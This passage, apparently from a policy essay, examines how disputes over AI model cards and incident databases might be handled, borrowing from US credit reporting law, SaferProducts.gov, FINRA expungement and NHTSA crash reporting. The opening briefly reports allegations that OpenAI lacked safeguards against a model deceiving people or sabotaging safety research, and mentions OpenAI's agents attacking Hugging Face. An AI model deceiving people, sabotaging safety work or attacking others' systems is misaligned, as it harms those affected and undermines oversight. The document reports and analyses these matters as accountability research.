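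The Midas Project said those safeguards should have included measures against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that this violated California's SB 53, which bars misleading statements about compliance with a published framework.

OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It pointed to a clarification in the system card that the extra measures are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

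Outsiders can properly examine only one of the two parts of this defence. They can compare the framework with the clarification, but whether the model had long-range autonomy depends largely on OpenAI's tests. The card's introduction describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks", which seems to weaken OpenAI's defence, but a coding assistant that works for hours while a programmer steers it may still fall short of what the framework means by autonomy.

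OpenAI may have intended this reading all along. But it clarified the rule in the card for the first model that the rule affected, and in a way that required fewer safeguards. An amendment to the framework before the launch, with the old wording alongside, would have been easier to trust. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for writing the standards by which they grade themselves, and this case supports that criticism.

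On 10 February the magazine moved OpenAI's denial higher in its article, changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation, and described the changes in a note. OpenAI therefore quickly got a dated revision to someone else's record, while the Midas Project had to make its case on its own site and in the press. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, so this is one of the few disputes over a developer's document that someone other than the developer could take to court.

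A similar argument came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who both thought the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical". Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Both relied on the framework's wording and public accounts of the attack, so they could responsibly do little more than ask.

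### Conflicting scores on one page

For benchmark scores, outsiders don't need the developer to change its card if readers can see other people's results next to it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, published in June, built a system for this. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. (The abstract and the introduction give slightly different totals, which is a little unfortunate in a paper about inconsistent reporting.)

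The system combines descriptions of benchmarks, data from test runs and basic facts about models. It first matches names that refer to the same thing, such as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another. It then gives each score an address with up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the exact measure. A score for algebra problems and a score for a whole mathematics test get different addresses, even if both sources called the test "MATH". The system also labels each result as reported by the developer or by a third party, and flags scores that diverge by more than 5% and differences in set-up.

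Conflicting results can therefore appear together without anyone first deciding which is right. The clinic's 78% could appear near the developer's 91%, with a flag on the gap. The flag wouldn't explain the gap, and often the data can't either. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure in the collection, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers filled in none.

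There is also usually no second result to compare. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold 51.9% of the time. This doesn't mean that half of all model cards are inaccurate, because the tests may have used different settings, and people may be more likely to retest a score that already looks odd. But it does suggest that a single reported score is a weak basis for buying a medical model.

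The format works for scores but has no obvious place for METR's objection to a survey or the Midas Project's reading of a safety rule.

### A registry of challenges

An outside registry could cover those objections too, without the developer's permission. The Midas Project already runs a dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations. A broader registry would link each challenge to a specific sentence in a specific version of a document. It would have to keep its own dated copy, because the developer can replace the original. An entry for METR's complaint about the survey might look like this.

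| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Anthropic's Risk Report, February 2026, with a saved copy |
| Claim | None of the 16 participants thought the model met the threshold |
| Objection | One participant never directly answered |
| Evidence | METR's review, citing correspondence with Anthropic |
| Proposed wording | One gave no direct answer; after follow-up, 15 put the chance below 50% |
| Developer's response | METR expects a revision |
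| Status | Open until someone confirms the new text |

A registry would help most with the last row. Someone would have to go back in June and check, then record the result with a date.

A challenge based on a new test needs more detail. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), evaluators should state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Stating the uncertainty would filter out many weak complaints. In the guide's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a customer who measures 83% has not refuted a card that reports 87%. The clinic has a better case because its score of 78 out of 100 gives a range of roughly 69% to 85%, which excludes the card's 91%, so the difference would still need explaining.

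The conflict-of-interest line matters because competitors would also use the registry. A competitor's objection can be sound, but readers should know who made it. Some evidence would have to stay private. ISED advises against publishing methods for bypassing a model's safeguards and suggests sharing them with the developer or trusted public bodies. In such cases, the registry could publish the disputed claim and a general description of the evidence.

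A registry couldn't make a developer answer a challenge, nor could it put a notice on the model card itself, as a journal does when it retracts a paper. Checking claims that depend on private evidence still requires someone with access to that evidence inside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of its risk reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. If challenges to the same section repeatedly went unanswered, such a body would have a good reason to request a review.

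Developers could make the registry much more useful with almost no effort by linking to it from their changelogs. If a developer refused, the registry would still list the challenges to its model card, but the clinic would see them before buying the model only if it already knew about the registry.

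## Credit reporting: a legal duty to investigate disputes

A registry can publish a challenge to a model card, but it can't make the developer answer. US law does require credit reporting agencies to respond to disputes. These agencies, such as Experian and TransUnion, keep files on people's debts and payments and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. If a consumer tells an agency that an item in their file is wrong, the agency must investigate free of charge, finish by a deadline and report the result.

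This duty comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Section 611 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, originally gave agencies "a reasonable period of time" to investigate. Congress replaced that phrase with a 30-day limit in 1996.

### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose Ana Ruiz applies for a mortgage in February 2026 and learns that her credit file lists a $1,840 debt to a furniture shop's finance company as unpaid, although she paid it in January. In the table, the agency takes as long as the law allows at every step.

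| Date in 2026 | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | The agency receives Ruiz's dispute, with a bank statement showing the payment | The 30 days begin |
| Friday 6 March | The agency forwards the dispute and the bank statement to the finance company | Five business days to notify the supplier, with all relevant information |
| Friday 20 March | Ruiz finds an email from the shop confirming the payment and sends it in | Relevant new information from the consumer allows up to 15 more days |
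| Wednesday 15 April | The finance company still can't find its records, so the agency deletes the debt | The agency must delete or modify anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable |
| Wednesday 22 April | Ruiz gets the result in writing, with a revised report | Five business days after the investigation ends |
| Monday 8 June | The finance company finds its records and certifies that the debt is complete and accurate; the agency puts it back | No reinsertion without the supplier's certification |
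| Monday 15 June | The agency tells Ruiz in writing that the debt is back | Five business days after reinsertion |

Nobody had decided by 15 April whether Ruiz had paid. The agency deleted the debt because the finance company couldn't support it in time, so the missing records counted against the company that was supposed to keep them. The agency could also have skipped most of the paperwork by deleting the debt in the first three business days, which gives agencies a reason to give in quickly.

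After the deletion, Ruiz could ask the agency to notify the mortgage lender, because the lender had received her report within the previous six months. For reports used in hiring, the period is two years. She could also ask how the agency had investigated, and the agency would have to tell her within 15 days.

When the debt reappears in June, Ruiz can dispute it again. If the finance company stands by its figures and the agency keeps the item, she can add a brief statement to her file. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write a clear summary. Later reports that list the debt must label it as disputed by her and include either her statement or an accurate summary of it.

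An agency may stop investigating a dispute if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the consumer hasn't given enough information to investigate. If Ruiz had written only "this is wrong", the agency might have closed her case. Within five business days of that decision, it would have had to tell her its reasons and what information it needed, which it could do with a standard form. She could then have tried again with that information.

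Congress gave veterans a faster way to dispute some medical debts. If a veteran sends proof that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for the bill, the credit reporting agency must delete the debt from the veteran's report and doesn't have to judge who is right.

### When the investigation is a database lookup

The finance company also has duties. *Robbin Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, lists what a supplier of credit information must do once an agency passes on a dispute. The supplier must investigate, review the information from the agency, report back, and tell the other agencies if it finds a mistake. It must also correct, delete or block any item it finds to be inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable.

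A consumer can sue a supplier that neglects this duty, but only if the dispute reached the supplier through an agency. If Ruiz complained directly to the finance company, it would still have to stop reporting a debt that was wrong, but only government officials could enforce that rule. Many people must make this mistake, since writing to the company with the records seems sensible.

Credit reporting agencies mostly forward disputes through a website called e-OSCAR. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes the system in its lawsuit against Experian. According to its *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), the credit reporting agency fills in a one-page form with the consumer's details, the account as currently reported, and a three-digit code giving the reason for the dispute. It can also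 add a short description and attach documents. The supplier replies with a two-digit code, and the two companies typically have no other contact about the dispute.

Suppose Ruiz had settled the $1,840 debt for $1,200 instead of paying it in full. The CFPB alleges that Experian's website had no option for a settled debt and that Experian told people in her position to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then translated this into code 106, which means only that the consumer disputes the account's status or history. Experian's staff used a more exact code for settlements, 010, when disputes came in by phone or post.

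A clerk at the finance company who receives code 106 will probably look up the account, see $640 outstanding and confirm the debt. This checks only that the company's database matches the agency's, which it almost certainly does because the agency got its figure from the company. The clerk could find the mistake only by seeing the settlement letter, and the CFPB alleges that Experian sometimes failed to attach such documents.

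According to the complaint, Experian also sometimes accepted an overdue balance larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the consumer had paid everything off. It told some consumers that it had "updated" an item, but the before-and-after pictures below that message showed no change. The CFPB also says that Experian forwarded more than 2 million disputes late between January 2018 and October 2021.

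According to the complaint, Experian's safeguard against reinsertion worked only if the same supplier reported the debt again. If that supplier sold the debt, the buyer could report it under a new name, and it would return to the consumer's file without a certificate or a warning.

These are allegations, and Experian is contesting the suit. But the company has an obvious incentive to use codes, since it typically processes over a million disputes a month and couldn't spend hours on each one.

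### How often the files are wrong

Congress also ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to measure the accuracy of credit reports. For the FTC's 2012 study, researchers chose 1,001 people to resemble the public in demographics and credit scores. The participants reviewed 2,968 reports with a trained helper. The researchers encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit standing, then compared their reports from before and after the disputes. Mithal, an FTC official, gave the counts to a Senate subcommittee.

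| Outcome | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially important error and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change | 206 | 21% |
| Credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | About 50 | 5% |

People in the last row had probably been paying too much for credit, or would have paid too much. One in 250 participants saw a score change of more than 100 points.

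Of the people who filed disputes, 79% got a change, but the share who were right could be higher or lower. The researchers counted any change as a confirmed error, and agencies have to delete what they can't verify, so a genuine debt would have counted as an error if the lender failed to reply. Some of the 56 people who got no change may have had valid disputes that a clerk checked against the same faulty database.

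*Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 3.9% of the people the FTC approached took part in its study. People who already suspected a mistake may have been more likely to join, and matching the sample on age or credit score wouldn't fully remove that bias. Turner and colleagues had run a similar study of 2,338 people for PERC, a research organisation, with a response rate of 4.1%. Their participants saw possible errors in 19.1% of the reports they checked, compared with 23.9% in the FTC's study.

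Turner and colleagues also complain, fairly, that journalists confuse rates per person with rates per report. About one in 20 people in the FTC study had a score change of more than 25 points, but the score rose by that much for only about 2% of reports. Most participants had three reports, and a serious error might be in only one. Anyone auditing an AI incident database would also have to choose whether to count errors by entry or by company. If each company had ten entries and one of the ten was wrong, the error rate would be 10% by entry and 100% by company.

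In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up on 121 people who had at least one unresolved dispute from the earlier study. Only 56 people had received no change at all, so many of the 121 must have had some items changed but not others. Thirty-seven now accepted that the disputed information was correct. The other 84, nearly 70%, still thought that some of it was wrong; 38 of them planned to continue disputing it, 42 planned to give up and four hadn't decided.

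The survey can't establish how many of the 84 were right. But half of the people who still believed they were right intended to drop the dispute, so a record keeper shouldn't take silence after a rejected complaint as agreement.

The follow-up also found two cases in which deleted items had come back, about 1% of the people whose reports had changed. This is much less alarming than the CFPB's account of debts returning through new owners. But the sample was small, and two cases are weak evidence about any one agency years later.

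### Facts, law and what someone can check

Agencies and suppliers have often argued that they need to investigate only factual disputes, such as whether a payment arrived, and not legal ones, such as whether the consumer owed the money. Federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states called a circuit, have disagreed with each other about this.

The Seventh Circuit's *Joseph Denan v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) is the clearest statement of the agencies' position. Denan, who lived in New Jersey, borrowed $1,600 at more than 300% interest from an online lender affiliated with a Native American tribe. After he stopped paying, the lender reported a debt of $2,689. Denan didn't dispute the amount or that he had taken out the loan, but he told TransUnion that the lender had issued it illegally.

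To agree with Denan, the agency would have had to decide whether the contract could apply tribal law, whether New Jersey's lending law voided the loan, and whether tribal immunity protected the lender anyway. The court said agencies are not tribunals and that he should have sued the lender. If a court had then declared the loan invalid and the agency had kept reporting it, he might also have had a claim against the agency.

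This seems right for *Denan*, but companies could also call a dispute a legal question as an excuse not to investigate it. In *Roberts v. Carter-Young*, a tenant in North Carolina disputed a former landlord's bill for damage to a flat. The debt collector asked the landlord whether the debt existed, and did nothing else. A trial court dismissed the tenant's suit because the dispute raised a legal question. The Fourth Circuit revived the suit in March 2025, holding that the tenant needed to show an error that the collector could objectively and readily verify, whether of fact or of law.

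The Second Circuit had already adopted this standard in *Sessa v. Trans Union*, as Financial Services Perspectives notes. The Eleventh Circuit did the same in *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations*, where the consumers had stopped paying for timeshares. They lost, but the court refused to exclude every legal dispute. The law firm Troutman (2026) quotes the court's view that a "straightforward application of law to facts" can be verifiable.

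The newer test divides disputes more usefully, because some legal questions are easy to answer and some factual ones are not. A clerk can answer the legal question of whether a bankruptcy court cancelled a debt by reading the court's order, but perhaps nobody can answer the factual question of whether a tenant burned a hole in a carpet once the landlord has thrown it out. Denan would probably have lost under either test, because his argument depended on three contested points of law. According to the National Law Review, *Roberts* also limits what suppliers must investigate, excluding disputes that need complex fact-gathering or the kind of legal analysis that courts do.

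*Ward*, decided on 20 July 2026, shows how hard this test can be on a consumer. Robbin Ward's daughter rented a flat in Texas in her father's name, using copies of his driving licence and social security card, and didn't pay all the rent. Ward, who lived in Colorado, told the collector that someone had stolen his identity. A jury found that the collector had investigated negligently and awarded him $500,000 for emotional distress.

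The Tenth Circuit reversed the verdict. Ward first had to prove that the debt report contained an error that the collector could readily verify. That depended on whether he was telling the truth about not knowing, and the documents available to the collector seemed to connect him to the flat. The collector didn't know that the online application had come from his daughter's workplace, or that she had posted videos of herself living there. The ruling also means that judges, rather than juries, decide whether a claim is verifiable, as the law firm McGuireWoods points out.

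Ward may have been telling the truth. The decision means only that the collector wasn't liable for failing to establish it.

### Enforcement

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025. In announcing the suit, the CFPB's director at the time, Rohit Chopra, accused the company of "sham investigations". Much of the first year was spent on whether the claims were filed in time. In May the court found some claims too old, and in August it dismissed the challenged claims again because the agreement pausing the time limit was with a related company, Experian Holdings. The CFPB amended its complaint a second time, and in October the court let the case go ahead. According to the CFPB's case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the two sides were still gathering evidence after a January 2026 ruling on Experian's defences.

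A consumer has a right to an answer within 30 days. The CFPB's suit against Experian had gone more than a year without a ruling on whether the company's answers were good enough. The suit has continued since the director who brought it left, which is some evidence that the CFPB takes the charges seriously.

Consumers also bring their own lawsuits. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting cases, and that AI tools are giving people more to complain about.

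Complaints have grown even faster. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before. The CFPB blames social media influencers and credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative items off their files, and is changing the portal in response. The total doesn't show how many complaints were baseless, and a firm that sends thousands of identical letters will sometimes be right. But any procedure that rewards complaints with deletion will attract people who make money by filing them.

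### What AI record keepers could borrow

Incident databases could copy much of the timetable. An editor could acknowledge a dispute, send the company's evidence to whoever supplied the claim, such as a journalist, and give a written answer with reasons after 30 days. The AI Incident Database is small enough that its editors could read each dispute letter in full instead of relying on codes.

They would still have to avoid the lookup problem. Suppose a newspaper reports that a warehouse robot crushed a worker's hand, and the manufacturer says the robot was switched off. If the editor rereads the article, finds that the entry matches it and closes the dispute, the editor has done much the same as the collector in *Roberts*. Rereading the article would catch a copying mistake, but it wouldn't test the newspaper's claim. In a proper answer, the editor would say whether they had checked the entry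 against the article or checked the claim itself.

The rule that unverifiable items must be deleted would do great damage to an incident database. A lender can usually confirm a debt from its own books, and it has a reason to reply because it wants the debt on file. A journalist gains nothing by answering a database editor, may have promised a source anonymity, and may have left the paper. Suppose 80 of 100 disputed entries are true and 20 are false, and in 30 days the editors can confirm 25 of the true ones and disprove 10 of the false ones. Deleting the remaining 65 would remove 10 more false entries but also 55 true ones, and companies would soon learn to dispute everything.

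Editors could instead label an unresolved entry as disputed, attribute the claim to the newspaper and include a short statement from the company. Attribution lets anyone confirm that the newspaper made the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is true, so the entry still needs the label and the statement.

The Act is also based on the assumption that the person complaining is the weaker party. Ruiz has a bank statement, while the finance company has the account history, staff and lawyers. In the warehouse case, the manufacturer has the robot's logs, and the injured worker may have only their own account of what happened. If a disputed report had to be deleted when it couldn't be verified within 30 days, the manufacturer could get it removed by withholding the logs.

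The rule on frivolous disputes suggests a better approach. If the manufacturer sends a denial without evidence, the editor could publish it as a reply but pause the investigation and ask for the logs from the hour of the accident. If the manufacturer refused, the entry would stay. A manufacturer with a real security reason not to give the editor the logs could show them to an outside engineer whom both sides trust.

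Individuals named in an entry need different treatment. A nurse or a solo lawyer is in much the same position as Ruiz, and European data-protection law gives people a separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. If an editor can't verify within 30 days that a nurse was involved in a dosing error, the editor could remove the name and keep the account of the error, since readers would lose very little and the nurse might avoid losing a job.

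The courts' test for verifiable errors would help editors decide which disputes to rule on. Editors can readily check a contract showing that another firm owned the hospital's triage tool, but they can't readily decide which fairness measure ProPublica should have used for COMPAS.

Disputes can also become verifiable later, as the one over the Tesla crash in Spring did when federal investigators published their findings. Similarly, under *Denan*, an agency can't simply go on reporting a debt after a court has ruled on the loan. An incident database could adopt a fixed rule that the editor must revise an entry within 30 days of learning that a court or an official investigator has contradicted it, no matter who tells them.

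A rule on reinsertion would be most useful for the OECD's monitor, where software adds entries from the news. If staff deleted a false incident in March, an article repeating the accusation in May could fall outside the four-day window and produce a new entry, much as a deleted debt reappears under a new owner's name. The monitor would have to compare new incidents with deleted ones by company, place and date, and hold any match until a person reviewed it.

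## Government databases that publish complaints and accusations

The US government runs databases that publish unproven complaints about named companies. These databases resemble AI incident databases more closely than credit files do, because credit files are private. Their rules for disputing an entry are often more detailed than those of privately run AI trackers.

The best-documented of these databases is SaferProducts.gov, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened in March 2011. It publishes reports of injuries, or risks of injury, from products such as ovens, toys and cots. About 97% of the published reports come from consumers. The CPSC doesn't guarantee their accuracy, and Congress requires it to tell readers so.

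The Consumer Federation of America's *SaferProducts.gov* (2016), a campaign group's review of the database's first five years, explains why Congress wanted it. An older law, still in force, limits what the CPSC can disclose about a named product without first consulting its manufacturer, so the public often did not learn of a hazard until a recall. Congress exempted the new database's consumer reports from that law and gave manufacturers different protections.

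### Publication by default

In a hypothetical case, a father reports to the CPSC that a cot's side rail came loose and trapped his daughter's arm. He must describe the product and the harm, name the manufacturer, give an approximate date and his contact details, and confirm that the account is true to the best of his knowledge. The CPSC keeps his name off the website and passes it to the manufacturer only if he agrees.

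*Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code sets the timetable. The CPSC should send the report to the manufacturer within five business days if practicable, and must normally publish it by the tenth business day after sending it. If the manufacturer claims that the report is materially inaccurate, the CPSC must delay publication, but by no more than five additional days. The father's report would therefore appear within about four weeks, even if the CPSC hadn't yet decided whether the manufacturer was right.

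Credit reporting law has the opposite default, requiring an agency to delete a debt it can't verify in time. The difference makes sense because holding back a genuine report about a cot leaves other parents using it, while deleting a genuine debt deprives a lender of some information about one borrower.

The law is less strict after publication. The CPSC must remove or correct a materially inaccurate entry within seven business days of determining that it is inaccurate, but the statute sets no limit on how long the investigation may take.

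Congress added the five-day delay in August 2011, after manufacturers complained that ten days was too short. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows that the CPSC had published 145 reports on time despite a claim of inaccuracy. The CPSC had resolved 133 of those claims within the ten days, and it resolved ten more by the fifteenth day. So the delay would have helped a few companies with little inconvenience to readers.

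A manufacturer can also comment on a report without proving it wrong. If the company asks, the CPSC publishes the comment with the report and leaves the father's words unchanged. The company has to confirm that its comment is true to the best of its knowledge, and anyone may challenge the comment as inaccurate. If the cot's manufacturer falsely wrote that it had already started a recall, the father could ask the CPSC to correct that statement. An AI incident database that published replies would need a similar rule, or a company could falsely deny a true accusation and nobody could challenge the denial.

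### Who has to prove what

To get the report itself changed, a manufacturer must show that it contains materially inaccurate information, as defined in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021). Information is materially inaccurate if it is false or misleading and important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. Whoever objects bears the burden of proof. The company must identify the exact passage, supply evidence, say what change it wants and explain whether a correction would be enough without removal. The CPSC recommends keeping the whole request to five pages to get a fast answer.

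If the CPSC agrees, it must, where possible, correct the report or add information rather than exclude it. It must also tell the company what it decided, which the AI Incident Database does not promise to do.

GAO counted 223 claims of material inaccuracy between the launch in March 2011 and 7 July of that year.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 149 |
| Of these, wrong manufacturer named | 119 |
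| Of these, no harm or risk of harm described | 14 |
| Of these, product not shown to be the source of the problem | 5 |
| Of these, product outside the CPSC's jurisdiction | 4 |
| Accepted in part | 18 |
| Rejected | 43 |
| Of these, company failed to prove its claim | 35 |
| In none of these groups, presumably still open | 13 |

The CPSC accepted two-thirds of the claims in full, but most of the successful ones showed only that the report named the wrong company. The father could easily make that mistake if the cot carried a shop's brand but was made by a factory he had never heard of. Correcting the name is important to the company, but it doesn't cast doubt on the accident, so the acceptance rate alone makes the database look less reliable than it is.

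Apart from those 119 claims, the CPSC had decided 91 and fully accepted 30 of them, or about a third. This figure is rough because at least one of the rejected claims was also about who was responsible. Companies won on causation in only five cases. In one, a service technician had found that a gas leak came from a loose pipe leading to a stove, not from the stove itself.

Rejecting a company's claim for lack of proof doesn't establish that the consumer was right. One manufacturer told GAO that showing a product hadn't caused an injury might require getting it back from the consumer and paying a laboratory to test it. Two industry representatives said that claims often required a lawyer, which small firms might not be able to afford. But two manufacturers that had filed claims said the process wasn't difficult when the disputed information was limited and clear. Both views are probably right,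 since a company can prove with one document that it never made a cot, but may need weeks to prove that a cot it did make was sound.

An AI company usually holds its own logs, whereas the cot's manufacturer has to ask the father for the cot. It is therefore fairer to put the burden of proof on an AI company than on most of the manufacturers in SaferProducts.gov. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers is an exception, because it may have no logs to give an editor who asks for them.

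### What readers see, and what it costs

The CPSC doesn't publish claims of inaccuracy alongside the reports, so someone reading about the cot can't tell whether the manufacturer challenged the report and lost, is still waiting for an answer, or never objected. SaferProducts.gov has replies and corrections, but its rules don't provide for labeling a report as disputed.

By June 2016 the database had 29,023 reports, and the Consumer Federation of America found that fewer than half included a comment from the manufacturer. Companies can comment privately, so the lack of a published comment isn't an admission or evidence that the company ignored the report. The same review found that about 63% of the manufacturers in the database had only one report, so if that report was wrong, the database would have no other reports about the company.

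CPSC's *Supporting Statement* for its 2026 request to continue collecting the information gives more recent numbers. The agency expects about 10,078 reports of harm, 2,584 manufacturer comments and 191 requests to treat information as materially inaccurate each year. It bases these estimates on recent years' submissions but does not give the outcomes of the inaccuracy requests.

Claims of inaccuracy have fallen from roughly four per 100 reports in the first months to two per 100, but the totals don't show why. Companies can now register their brand names so that reports go to the right firm, which may have prevented many simple mistakes. Companies may also have decided that disputing a single consumer complaint isn't worth the trouble, or learned that claims about causation usually fail.

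In the statement, the CPSC estimates that a company spends 165 minutes on a claim of inaccuracy submitted through the website, and that all such claims together take half a year of one employee's time, or between five and six hours of staff time per claim. At that rate, a volunteer-run AI database would struggle with 191 disputes a year but could probably manage 20.

Much less is known about who reads the reports. GAO's *Awareness, Use, and Usefulness of SaferProducts.gov* (2013) found that the CPSC collected no data on who was searching the site. GAO tested the site with 37 consumers in three cities. None had heard of it, and some expected a list of safe products. The group was too small to represent the country, but without better data nobody can say how many sales companies lose to false reports or how many injuries true reports prevent.

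### Company Doe

In 2011 one manufacturer sued to keep a report off the site. According to Justia's *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the accusation was that the company's product had caused an infant's death. The CPSC had cut passages it considered inaccurate and offered the company several versions, but the two couldn't agree on a text. The manufacturer filed the suit as "Company Doe" and asked the court to seal the case.

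The company had some reason to ask for secrecy, because if the report was false, a public lawsuit would spread the accusation it was trying to stop. According to Midpage's *Company Doe v. Public Citizen*, the two sides argued the whole case in secret during the nine months the trial court took to decide whether to seal it. The court then ruled for the company, prohibited publication of the report and allowed the company to stay anonymous. Public Citizen, one of three consumer groups that had objected to the secrecy, says the public version of the October 2012 decision had crucial portions blacked out.

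*Federal Appeals Court Hears Argument Regarding Sealing of 'Company Doe' Challenge* (2013), by the law firm Crowell, reports that the CPSC dropped its own appeal. The consumer groups continued with theirs and won in April 2014. *4th Circuit Unmasks Company Doe Unseals Entire Record in CPSC Database Case* (2014), by the law firm Mintz, quotes the Fourth Circuit's holding that the sealing order "violated the public's right of access under the First Amendment". The court also held that the trial judge should not have let the company use a pseudonym. In May the company identified itself as Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers.

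The appeal was about secrecy, so it left in place the trial court's ruling for Ergobaby that the report didn't belong in the database. Ergobaby's name still became publicly linked to the accusation, and the lawsuit may well have brought the accusation to more people than the database entry would have.

The Consumer Federation of America, one of the three groups, argues that the decision stopped companies from fighting every report anonymously. By late 2016, no other company had sued over a report. That could be because of the ruling, or because a five-page claim is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

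The trial court could have taken a middle course. A judge or an AI record keeper can keep a child's medical records or a company's security details confidential and still let the public know who is disputing what and who won.

### Doctors and banks

The National Practitioner Data Bank, which the US Department of Health and Human Services runs, gives the subject of a report more ways to object. It holds reports of malpractice payments and disciplinary action against doctors and other health workers. Hospitals and licensing boards can search it by name, but the public can't.

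If a hospital reports that it has suspended a surgeon, the data bank notifies the surgeon, who can add a statement and mark the report as disputed. Anyone who looks up the surgeon then gets the report, the statement and the notice of the dispute. The surgeon must first try to settle the matter with the hospital, and can ask the department for a review if that hasn't worked after 60 days. The department can have an inaccurate report corrected, or void one that the hospital shouldn't have filed.

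The department reviews only whether the report accurately describes what the hospital did and whether the rules called for a report. It doesn't decide whether the surgeon deserved the suspension. Similarly, an AI database's editor can check whether an entry accurately describes a newspaper story without deciding whether the story is true.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database covers far more cases, with less review of each. The bureau designed it to publish a complaint about a bank or other financial company once the company confirms that the consumer is a customer or after 15 days, whichever comes first. This check should catch many complaints that name the wrong company, the error behind most successful claims at SaferProducts.gov. The bureau doesn't verify the rest of the complaint.

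The company replies publicly by choosing from a fixed list of responses, such as that it disputes the facts or believes it acted properly. This is quick and keeps customers' private details out of the replies. But a bank that can prove the customer misread a statement has to pick the same sentence as a bank with no defence.

The bureau was still taking complaints in 2026, but millions arrived each year, too many to investigate each one as the CPSC investigates its 191 claims. An AI incident database will face a similar problem if software starts filing its reports, and the first thing to automate is probably the check that a report names the right company.

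### Brokers who had complaints deleted

Readers can't study an entry that is gone, so none of these figures show what happens when a record keeper removes too much. Research on US stockbrokers avoids this problem. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers under federal oversight, runs a public website called BrokerCheck, where investors can look up customer complaints against a broker. A broker can ask arbitrators to recommend expungement, which deletes the complaint once a court confirms the recommendation. The grounds are supposed to be narrow, for example that the claim was false or that the broker was not involved.

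*Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examined 6,660 requests for expungement made between 2007 and 2016. Arbitrators' decisions stay public even when the complaint disappears from BrokerCheck, so the study could identify the brokers and follow their later records. Brokers who had obtained an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct.

If arbitrators had deleted only baseless complaints, these brokers' rate of new misconduct would probably have been much closer to the average. Some of the gap may come from the kind of work they did, since a broker who sells risky products to retired people will attract more complaints, fair and unfair, than one who rarely meets a customer. The ratio also can't show which deleted complaints were true. If 2% of average brokers committed new misconduct in some period, only about 6.6% of the expunged group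 would. But an investor choosing a broker would still have wanted to know about the complaint, because it helped to predict future misconduct.

This could happen partly because of how the hearings worked. The customer had often settled and had no reason to return, and the broker's firm frequently did not want to oppose the request. In those cases, the arbitrators decided after hearing only one side.

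FINRA has since made expungement harder. From 2014 it barred brokers and firms from requiring customers to agree not to oppose expungement as a condition of a settlement. Further changes took effect in October 2023. If a broker requests expungement separately from the customer's own case, three randomly selected arbitrators with special training must agree unanimously. Brokers also face deadlines for making requests, and state regulators get notice and can take part in the hearing.

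AI record keepers most need to copy the last change. When a company asks an editor to remove an entry, the journalist who reported the event and the person who was harmed may not know about the request. The editor should tell them, where it is safe, and give them a week or two to respond. Many won't answer, and when they don't, the database could have one of its own people argue for keeping the entry.

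### Crash reports that companies write themselves

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It publishes much of the data. Because the companies file the reports themselves, any dispute is likely to come from a reader, as with a model card.

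Companies have to report serious cases within days, often before anyone has examined the car. When they learn more, they submit an updated version, which replaces the earlier one as the company's account. This is a sensible way to handle early uncertainty, and the AI Incident Database's entry on the Tesla crash in Spring would have benefited from similar updates. But the updates aren't independent corrections, so if a company first reports that its software was on and later that it was off, readers need to know what evidence led to the change.

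That evidence may be hard to find, because NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. If a company does so, readers can learn the date, place and make of car but not what happened. Someone who was in the other vehicle could give a journalist their own account, but couldn't check it against the company's withheld description.

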